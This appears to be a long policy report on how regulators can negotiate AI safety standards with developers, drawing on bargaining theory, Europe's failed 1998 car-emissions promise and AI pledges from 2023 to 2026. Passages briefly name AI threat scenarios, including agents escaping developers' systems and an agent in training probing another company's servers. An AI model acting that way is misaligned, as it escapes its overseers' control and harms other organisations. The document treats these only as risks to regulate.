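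The paradox also depends on the pair acting through one person. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai considers three people dividing a sum of money. One values every extra dollar equally, while the other two value each extra dollar less than the last and so bargain less hard. When all three bargain separately, the first gets half and the others get a quarter each. If the pair sends one representative, their combined share drops from a half to a third. If they instead sign a contract on dividing their winnings that gives one of them reason to bargain as hard as the first person, their combined share can rise to two thirds. Imai warns that the member who proposes such a contract gains from it, but the partner may be no better off.

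These examples all involve pure bargaining, in which nothing happens unless everyone agrees. *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* (Chae and Heidhues) finds that forming a group does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, but can when some of the parties could gain without the rest. A regulator is usually in the second situation, because one developer's signature is useful even if another refuses.

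### What one signature is worth on its own

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied a firm that has to reach agreement with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups choose to organise jointly if the firm can use one in place of the other, and separately if it needs both.

The same reasoning applies to a regulator and two developers. Suppose agreement with both developers is worth 100 to the regulator. In separate talks, the regulator and each developer expect the other developer to sign, so they split equally only the value that this developer's agreement adds. The developers take their share as concessions, such as lighter terms, later deadlines or government contracts.

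| | One signature alone is worth 80 | One signature alone is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What the other signature adds | 20 | 90 |
| Separate talks: each developer gets | 10 | 45 |
| Separate talks: the regulator keeps | 80 | 10 |
| Single speaker: the developers share | 50 | 50 |
| Single speaker: the regulator keeps | 50 | 50 |

If one signature alone is worth 80 out of 100, the regulator can do without either developer, so each bargains over only the remaining 20. A single speaker could threaten to withhold both signatures at once, which would raise the developers' combined share from 20 to 50. If one signature alone is worth 10, either developer can remove 90 of the 100 by refusing. Both can use that threat to demand a large share, and together they take 90. A single speaker can make the threat only once, so the regulator keeps 50 instead of 10.

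In general, if one signature alone is worth *s*, the developers get 100 − *s* in separate talks and 50 through a single speaker. The speaker helps the developers if *s* is above 50 and the regulator if it is below 50. The exact shares are less reliable than the prediction of which side gains. If *s* is 0, the regulator gets nothing under this formula, but would get a third in Harsanyi's case of three parties at one table. Either way, the regulator does better when the developers negotiate through a single speaker.

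Heidhues (2000), in *Employers' Associations, Industry-wide Unions, and Competition*, finds the same pattern between companies. Workers at two firms gain from a joint union if the firms' products are substitutes. Chae and Heidhues (2003), in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power*, add a reason to combine that doesn't depend on substitution. Under certain conditions, risk-averse negotiators bargain more boldly as an alliance because its members share the loss if a negotiation fails. This might make an alliance attractive to a small developer that one failed negotiation could ruin.

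So far, everyone has known what everyone else would accept. Konrad and Cusack (2013), in *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, drop that assumption and let an outsider make one final demand of each of two players. Suppose the outsider is a regulator, the players are AI developers, and the strictest standard each developer would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator doesn't know either developer's limit, so its best demand is 50 from each. Each accepts half the time, so the expected total strictness is 50 × 0.5 × 2 = 50.

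If the developers instead negotiate as a group in which either can veto the deal for both, and their limits are unrelated, a demand of 50 would succeed only a quarter of the time, so the regulator lowers it to 33. Both developers accept that demand in 44% of cases. Each developer's expected gain rises only from 12.5 to 14.8, because the group wins easier terms but also loses some deals that one member would have liked. Both effects reduce the regulator's expected total, which falls from 50 to about 30.

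Players behaved similarly in the laboratory experiment reported in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, where two players could bargain with a third either separately or through a joint venture. The theory predicted that they would bargain separately, but many combined. Combining did not significantly change their own payoffs, but it reduced the third player's. A regulator should therefore want developers to have a single speaker only where it needs nearly all of them to sign, and even then it should resist giving each developer a veto.

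### Which AI risks need every signature

Whether two developers are replaceable or indispensable can depend on the purpose. The entries below are judgements that assume the two developers have similar models.

| Risk or task | What one developer's signature achieves alone | Whom a single speaker helps |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test for a new hazard | Most of the gain, if it publishes the test | The developers |
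| Agents escaping from a developer's own systems | About half | Neither very much |
| Criminals using a model for cyberattacks | Little, if the rival's model is as capable and less guarded | The regulator |
| Theft of model weights | Little, because a thief needs only one capable model | The regulator |
| Training new models more slowly | Little, if the rival uses the time to take the lead | The regulator |

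Suppose each of two developers has a 10% chance per year of a serious accident involving an escaped agent, and a standard would remove that risk. If neither adopts the standard, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This rises to 90% if one adopts it and 100% if both do. The first developer to adopt it thus provides 9 of the 19 percentage points gained, or 47%, which is close to the 50% at which a single speaker would make no difference. A regulator can therefore negotiate containment rules with one developer at a time and lose little.

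Misuse is different because the attacker chooses the model. If A's safeguards block a request for help with an attack but B's equally capable model provides it, A has only delayed the attacker by a few minutes. If a regulator negotiates with A and B separately, each will demand large concessions, because the other's agreement achieves little without its own. A speaker for both would help, but only if it really represents every developer with a comparable model. If a third such developer stays out, attackers can use its model, and the regulator will have gained very little from its concessions to A and B.

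The answer also depends on how far apart the developers' capabilities are. If A's model can plan an attack that no other model will manage for a year, A's signature alone removes most of that danger for the year, and the regulator should go to A directly. Once B catches up, the regulator needs both signatures. Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests the regulator will soon need several signatures for most kinds of misuse. If Anthropic and OpenAI are pulling away from the rest, as the blogger Alberto believes, two signatures might be enough for longer.

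### What an association does to its members' positions

The single speaker in these models can settle everything on its members' behalf. Members of real associations have different costs and must approve what the speaker negotiates. If approval must be unanimous, the most reluctant member sets the terms, as developer C did with its ceiling of 20 in the earlier example.

An association can avoid that in two ways. First, willing members can compensate reluctant ones, an arrangement Konrad and Cusack call a coalition with strong ties. In their model, members truthfully tell each other what the deal is worth to them, then divide the gain equally. To do this, competing AI developers would have to reveal their costs and product plans, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its costs. Second, the association can accept one target for the whole industry and assign different duties to its members.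 Europe's car makers took the second approach.

Large members can also dominate. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups suffer less from free riding than large ones, especially if one member gains enough from the shared benefit to pay for it alone. Frontier developers are few and rich, so they could easily fund an association. But if one or two of them pay most of its costs, they will expect it to favor standards that suit their products. A company that sells access through its servers might back strict monitoring after release, knowing a rival that publishes its weights cannot comply.

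Even a well-funded body has to satisfy both its members and the government it deals with. Schmitter and Streeck (1999), in *The organization of business interests*, call these pressures the logic of membership and the logic of influence. Behrens (2015) notes in *Structure and Competing Logics* that scholars have described the tensions inside employers' associations in such terms for decades. An association that never goes beyond its members' wishes has little to offer a government, but if it concedes too much, members ignore it or leave. It is therefore least able to bind its members when the regulator most needs it to. For example, if a voluntary body fined Meta heavily for breaking a safety standard, Meta might soon leave, and the body would no longer represent the whole industry.

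### The car makers' promise of 1998

In December 1994, Europe's environment ministers asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study whether new cars could emit as little as 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km). The Commission's environment department favoured taxes or sanctions, while its industry department wanted to work with the car makers. In 1996 the Commission asked their lobby, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), to make a commitment on behalf of the whole European industry.

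*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) uses the private archives of ACEA and of PSA, the French maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars, to show how divided the car industry was. French and Italian companies sold mostly small and medium-sized cars, while Daimler-Benz, BMW and Volvo sold large ones. The table shows the results of two simple ways of bringing average emissions down to 140 g/km, calculated from figures the industry's statisticians compiled in 1998.

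| Car maker | Emissions (g/km) | Cut needed if everyone must reach 140 | Level if everyone cuts by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 17% | 127 |
| PSA | 173 | 19% | 130 |
| Volkswagen | 182 | 23% | 137 |
| BMW | 201 | 30% | 151 |
| Daimler-Benz | 227 | 38% | 170 |

Equal levels would have required Daimler-Benz to cut twice as much as PSA. Equal percentages would have let Daimler-Benz emit 170 g/km while PSA, already one of the cleanest, had to reach 130. Each side promoted the rule that suited it. In 1995 the German manufacturers' association promised a 25% cut from 1990, when German emissions peaked. PSA and Renault had joined a common association but kept the right to speak for themselves, and in 1996 they promised their government an absolute level of 150 g/km under an older test. That required a cut of only 2% from PSA and 6% from Renault. According to Milor, they hurried to announce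 it to influence the talks between ACEA and the Commission.

ACEA's offer in 1995 was a 15% cut by 2005, well below the German pledge. The company heads agreed on it after "difficult discussions", according to an internal document. ACEA planned to use the figure only in private meetings, as proof that the industry could do no more. A government that hears such a number from an industry's only speaker may mistake what the members could agree on for a technical limit.

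In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised that its members' new cars would average 140 g/km of CO2 by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations gave the European Commission the same promise for 2009. In its recommendation (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1999), the Commission threatened to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the failure was caused by factors outside ACEA's responsibility.

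Milor argues that the Commission's industry department manoeuvred the companies into this deal, contrary to the common view that the industry dictated it. She argues that the companies accepted because the European Parliament might have tightened a binding law. The department gained influence at Parliament's expense. Her evidence comes from the industry's side, and the balance of power may look different once the public archives open and historians can read the Commission's papers. Either way, the companies avoided binding CO2 limits for a decade.

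The yearly averages appear in the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Year | European makers (ACEA), g/km | Japanese makers, g/km | Korean makers, g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 180.9 | 185.5 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 177.9 | 186.8 |
| 2002 | 165.6 | 174.9 | 184.7 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 173.3 | 180.0 |
| 2004 | 161.8 | 170.9 | 168.7 |
| 2005 | 161.1 | 167.4 | 167.8 |
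| 2006 | 160.8 | 162.5 | 165.4 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 160.5 | 161.3 |
| 2008 | 153.3 | 154.8 | 150.8 |

ACEA missed its target by 13 g/km, or by about 12 after a small correction for a change in the test. From 2000 it needed to cut 3.8 g/km a year, but until 2007 it managed less than 2. Between 2004 and 2006 its average fell by only 1 g/km in total. The shortfall was already apparent in the 2003 figures. According to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), the average new car in the 15 older member states emitted almost 12% less that year than in 1995. This was about half the 25% cut the target required, after eight of the thirteen years.

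### Why the promise failed

Campaigners blamed the collective target. In *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, an editorial for the environmental group T&E, Curtis complained that individual brands hid behind their associations' averages and were neither punished for failing nor rewarded for succeeding. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* reported that the companies' individual commitments towards the target were unknown. Investors could not tell what each company had to do, nor could the public see which companies had fallen behind.

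The incentives support this explanation. If a car maker with a tenth of ACEA's sales cut its emissions by 10 g/km, ACEA's average would fall by 1 g/km. That company would pay the whole cost, while its rivals would share the benefit of avoiding a law. With a published list of duties, the Commission would at least have known which companies to press. The Korean figures partly fit this explanation too. The Korean association had only three members, so each had a larger share of the result. The association's average fell by 35 g/km between 2000 and 2008, twice as much as ACEA's. But the Korean makers began with higher emissions, and a change in the models they sold could also explain much of the fall.

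Another explanation is that buyers wanted bigger cars. According to the Commission, new cars' average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2007, and their average weight rose by 32 kg between 2004 and 2007. Heavier, more powerful cars use more fuel, which cancelled part of the technical progress. But car makers choose what to build and advertise, so they cannot blame all of this on their customers. They also benefited from a market shift to diesel cars, which emitted less CO2 than petrol cars. Diesel's share of sales rose from 31% to 51% between 2000 and 2008, which alone would have lowered average emissions by about 3 g/km at 2000 emission levels.

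The legal threat may also have been too weak or too distant. The European Commission could check progress in 2003, but it described the target ranges for that period as only indicative. T&E complained in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that official monitoring was regularly late. And because the Commission had promised to consider outside causes, ACEA could hope to avoid a law by blaming its customers.

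The best evidence that the threat of a law helped comes from 2008, when a binding law was close and ACEA's average emissions fell by almost 5 g/km, more than in the previous three years together. Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* reports that BMW cut its emissions by 10%, while nine of the fourteen largest makers managed 4% or less. Companies further from the voluntary and new legal targets generally made more progress. However, T&E's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes that year's new fuel-saving models to record oil prices and new car taxes as well as to the coming law. The Commission says the economic crisis may also have contributed. The threat probably helped, but these figures cannot show how much.

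The lack of individual duties and the weak threat probably made each other worse. A company had little reason to fear a law that would follow from the companies' combined failure, regardless of what that company did. The European Union (2009) replaced the promise with a regulation that sets a target for each manufacturer. In assessing options for that law, European Commission officials had to consider who should be responsible for the cuts and how to share the burden between car makers. The Commission had left that task to ACEA for ten years, and ACEA had not solved it.

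An average would work even worse for AI safety than it did for the climate, because one developer's careful testing cannot offset the danger of another's model. If an association of AI developers negotiates a standard, the agreement should specify each member's duty from the start.

### What to ask before accepting a body as representative

The European Commission checked ACEA's promise against the Commission's guidelines for environmental agreements and approved it. The promise had a clear numerical target and a defined way of measuring it, which is more than many AI commitments have. It also raised no problem under competition law, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. A regulator that wants to avoid ACEA's result needs stricter criteria than the ones the Commission used.

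1. Estimate what one signature is worth. If the leading developer alone would provide more than half of the safety gain, deal with it separately. A speaker would mainly help the industry.
2. Get the mandate in writing, including the subjects it covers and the strictest standard the speaker may accept.
3. Measure coverage by risk. List every developer outside the body whose model could do the same harm. The planned Standards Authority, for example, cannot deliver a rule on misuse for the whole frontier if Meta stays out.
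4. Find out how the body votes and who pays for it. If each member has a veto, expect the most reluctant member's terms. If votes follow fees, ask the smaller members separately whether they can live with the result.
5. Have each member sign for its own duty, and publish the duties. If some must stay confidential for security reasons, the regulator should still hold the full list.
6. Ask what the body can do to a member that breaks its word, and whether it has ever done so. A body without penalties can still draft tests or circulate incident reports, but its promise is not worth giving up a law for.
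7. Fix an interim date early enough to change course, with results due within a few months and a stated consequence for each member that falls behind. For AI models this probably means months after signature, where the car makers had years.
8. Write down in advance which outside events would excuse a failure. Customer demand for more capable models should not be one of them, because every developer can predict it.
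9. Keep the right to talk to members directly. PSA and Renault never stopped lobbying their own government while ACEA spoke for them, and a regulator that hears only the association will learn about such splits last.

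## Pledges that governments collected company by company

Governments have collected pledges from AI developers individually, without waiting for them to appoint a common representative. Four times between 2023 and 2026, a government or, in one case, a king brought the leading companies together, and each company accepted the same short text. No company negotiates for the others, and if one breaks its pledge, the rest are still supposed to keep theirs.

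Because every company signs the same text, the most reluctant one can keep the terms weak for all, as developer C did in the earlier example. A government could avoid this by leaving that company out or by adding an annex in which willing companies promise more, though none of the four texts has one.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced AI safety pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. xAI and the Chinese developers never joined.

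The companies made eight promises. They would test models for dangerous abilities, using outsiders as well as their own staff, and share information about risks. They would guard unreleased model weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to research harm to society and to work on society's biggest problems. The text contains no deadlines or penalties. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out at the time that it also left open who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

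*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), archived by AGORA, notes that the administration was also preparing an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order that October, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress never passed the legislation.

Even the scope of the promises is uncertain. Those about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, they cover every leading model released since, but if the frontier moves with the industry, a developer that always stays a month behind the leader never has to test its models under these promises.

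In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

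These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them on an open server. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. But a company could publish an outside auditor's verdict without describing its defences, so a zero means the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise. The study scored only signatories, so it can't show how much they would have disclosed without the pledge. The average also counts Apple as heavily as OpenAI, so it is a poor measure of how much of the risk the promises covered.

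### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including Nvidia. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not join.

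Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model came close to them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The only penalty for failing to publish was embarrassment in Paris.

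This was a better design than the 2023 one because anyone can check whether a document exists on a given date. But each company chose its own thresholds, so one could keep the promise by setting its limit at a model that helps a beginner break into a home router, and another by setting it at a model that can shut down a national power grid unaided.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. These twelve probably accounted for more than 60% of the risk, because they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, though not Mistral or Zhipu. The count also doesn't show delays. For example, xAI released a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August.

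*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the quality of the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. The criteria go well beyond what the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. But hardly any company specified the level of capability at which it would pause development, and this gap is harder to excuse because such a threshold is close to the core of what the companies promised.

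Counting and grading the published frameworks cannot show whether engineers follow them when a release is late. Later counts will also be harder to interpret, because California has required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, and a new one may result more from that law than from the Seoul pledge. The pledge may have helped bring about the law, because it gave legislators a type of document that most of the big developers had already produced.

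The Seoul pledge gave nobody the authority to decide whether a company had kept it. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

One of the companies drafted the September 2026 pledge, and the government provided the occasion. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for Xi Jinping, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about a pact. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the big companies could accept before their next meeting with President Trump, and circulated a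 draft. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Huang and administration officials helped shape it.

Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Stan reports that their companies did not sign. No foreign developer signed either.

Two weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that each laboratory could act on its own, and his draft of the pledge fits that view. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the text, in which the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that the pledge contains nothing about slowing down. Dario Amodei signed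 it even though he had called for a slowdown on 12 September.

The substance is a chain of four checks inside and around each company. Suppose an AI agent in training starts probing another company's servers.

1. Internal controls should detect what the agent is doing.
2. An internal team should make sure that the alarm worked and that somebody fixes the fault.
3. An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the company's controls work as intended.
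4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and see that the repairs happen.

The arrangement is sensible and resembles how banks organise their risk controls, but the Accord's wording is a problem. Its signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four checks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that no one can prove such a statement false. Its author is a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS may accept only agreements that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The companies use "will" only to promise to meet regularly and establish standards. Near the end, however, they add that they "are committed to doing this", so the text could be quoted both to deny that they made a firm commitment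 and to claim that they did.

The people who signed the accord also described it differently. In The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), Trump says the companies will police themselves, and Zuckerberg says the accord should assure customers that the technology works as intended. Elon Musk says the companies agreed to grade each other's homework. None of the four checks has one company examine another. If Musk expects companies to do this and Zuckerberg does not, they will disagree about what counts as a breach.

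No shared test exists to settle such disagreements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not adopt a common auditor or a single testing method. Nautilus quotes the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who objects that they left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. One company's external auditor could therefore be a testing organisation given three months with the company's strongest model, with the safeguards switched off, while another's could be an accounting firm paid to confirm that a safety policy exists.

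The page had no dates until 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies (with SpaceX now in place of xAI) and set some. The wording comes from a White House statement that Reuters reported in The Standard, and the last column is a judgement.

| Date | What is due | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes its powers |
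| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor | The auditor's name, and the scope of the work if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | An announced process for internal controls | The announcement, but not whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it met, though the company only "will aim to" hold the meeting |

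The order of these dates is odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would check. The board committee is due to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so its first meeting may have almost nothing to review. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that any repercussions for missing them are unknown.

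### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

Britain's version began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited the companies to Dumfries House in Scotland. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks. The talks produced ten principles, which the companies helped draft and the foundation published on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception.

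It is unclear which companies have accepted the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed, and that royal sources treat attendance at the reception as a sign of support. It does not name Meta or SpaceX among the guests. A regulator would struggle to hold a company to principles it may never have accepted. The principles also set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty.

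The subjects are more serious than those of the Accord. The drafters wanted humans to keep the decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty. They also wanted red lines against biological weapons, attacks on critical systems, and AI that copies itself without permission. But they wanted those red lines set through international agreement, which leaves the work to governments. The companies could probably accept such strong language because it assigns no task to any particular company.

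The principles might still contribute to a global AI agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to ratify such an agreement in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute, quoted in the same report, thinks Britain can convene the companies partly because it isn't competing with the United States and China. A government able to convene them could use the principles as an agenda, but it would have to write the duties itself.

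### What the procedure buys

The table shows which developers joined each pledge.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Dumfries 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a named guest |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Attended, did not sign | Took part |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes | Not a named guest |
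| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | Yes | Took part |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Not a named guest |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No | No | No | Not named guests |

The clearest advantage of pledges is that governments can collect them faster than legislatures usually pass laws. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and the Dumfries talks took less than three months. A pledge also needs no common representative, so the companies don't have to argue over who speaks for whom. This allowed the White House to get Meta and Anthropic to sign the same document two weeks after their heads had publicly disagreed about coordination.

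A pledge also gets senior people to attend meetings, and their signatures make it harder for subordinates to ignore the promise. Their interest fades quickly, though. Huang went to Dumfries House in September but missed the palace reception in December. The National reports that Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the first meeting and a regional policy leader to the second. A regulator needs to deal with someone who can order a test or delay a release, and a policy director usually can't.

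Companies can agree within a week only on wording that changes little. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered more than the Accord contains by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Five of the Accord's six signatories had also joined the 2023 commitments, which included external testing, and three years later they again promised to hire outsiders. The new promise is broader, since it covers an audit of a company's controls rather than a test of one model, but a negotiator should ask whether the companies kept the earlier promise before accepting a new one.

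Vague wording also removes a pledge's only penalty, public embarrassment. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each gained 2 by cutting its safety test short. If the loss of trust from a proven breach would lower a developer's payoff by 10, the developer keeps its word when outsiders can prove half of all breaches, but not when the wording is so vague that they can prove only one in ten. Precise wording can therefore make a voluntary pledge work without a fine, if the company cares about its reputation and outsiders check its compliance.

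Pledges suit tasks that place little burden on the company and are easy for outsiders to see, such as publishing a framework or naming an auditor. They work poorly for limits on training speed, because a company could gain far more by cheating than it would lose in trust.

### Signs that a pledge is failing

Most of these signs appear before the first accident, and several are already visible in the Accord.

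| Warning sign | The Accord in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The companies state beliefs or aims where they could state duties | Yes. They used "believe" and "should" in September, and "will aim to" in December |
| Signatories explain the text differently | Yes. Zuckerberg and Musk describe different agreements |
| Nobody has defined the test | Yes, although the companies have promised to meet and set standards |
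| Important developers stay out | Partly. Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer are missing |
| A new promise repeats an old one | Partly. External testing dates from 2023 |
| Deadlines pass without results | Too early to tell |
| Companies do the cheap, visible items and skip the costly ones | Too early. Weight security was the skipped item in 2023 |
| A breach has no consequence | Probably. No official has named one |

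A missing test is the most serious of these, because without one nobody can tell whether the later signs have appeared. The task force could fix much of this before the first deadline by sending all six companies the same short form. The form should cover who the auditor is, who pays for the work, which models the auditor may examine, whether those include versions without safeguards, when the first report is due, and who may read it. The White House could publish the answers side by side, so that readers could distinguish a company that had hired an accounting firm to read its policies from one that had let testers examine its strongest model.

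The December deadline is unlikely to reveal much about Anthropic or OpenAI, because the evaluators they have already promised would probably satisfy it. It is a better test of Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. The minimum standards due on 31 January will reveal more about all six companies, because each must decide what its own models may not do. If most of the six keep those standards private, outsiders will again have to score companies on what they choose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did in 2025.

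## Drafting a common code through independent chairs

Unlike these pledges, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 came after a law. The EU passed the AI Act, then appointed thirteen independent experts to work out what developers should do to meet it. The code is the fullest example of a regulator coordinating AI developers without an industry representative. The experts consulted the developers, but no developer had authorised them to negotiate, and they could not bind anyone. Only the Act is binding, and it applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including those that reject the code.

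### The duty behind the code

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the Act's two layers of duties for these models. All developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

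These duties are too general for an outsider to check. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days a company has to report an incident. It therefore required the AI Office, the European Commission's AI unit, to organise the drafting of a code by 2 May 2025. The code is meant to serve until Europe adopts formal technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. If the drafting failed, the Commission could write common rules itself. Developers had little to gain from letting the drafting fail, because the legal duty would have remained.

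### How the chairs worked

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office called for participants. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, more than 1,000 expressed interest and the office approved nearly 400 organisations. In September the Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Most of the thirteen were researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

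The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each one after participants commented in writing and at meetings. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. As Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this was three weeks before the duties took effect.

The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Mistral and other European developers were also invited. The chairs had good reason to hold these meetings, because only a developer knows how long a test takes or what access an outside tester would need.

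No developer had a veto over the text, so the chairs could keep a provision that Meta disliked. But each developer could refuse to sign, which gave reluctant developers bargaining power because the Commission badly wanted signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers.

### Three safety provisions

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. The table compares three of its provisions with the Act.

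| Subject | What the Act requires | What the final code adds | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Tests of the model, which the company may run itself | Independent outsiders also test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator | Whom to hire, and whether it thinks an exception applies |
| Risk thresholds | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, with no stated limit | The company defines levels of risk, mostly by what the model can do, and does not release a model whose risk is unacceptable | Where the limit lies |
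| Incident reporting | A report "without undue delay" | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | How hard to look for incidents |

External evaluation is the best example of how a provision changed during drafting. The first draft called for independent expert assessment in general terms. The March draft called for outside assessments of a model's systemic risks before release, and the final text calls for outside evaluations of the model. Evaluating a model is a smaller job than judging a company's whole risk assessment, and the exceptions are open to dispute. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The final text still kept the duty, which goes further than the Act.

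Every version of the code let companies set their own thresholds, as the 2024 Seoul pledge did. But signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks and their reasons, and the office can challenge them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving developers this much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

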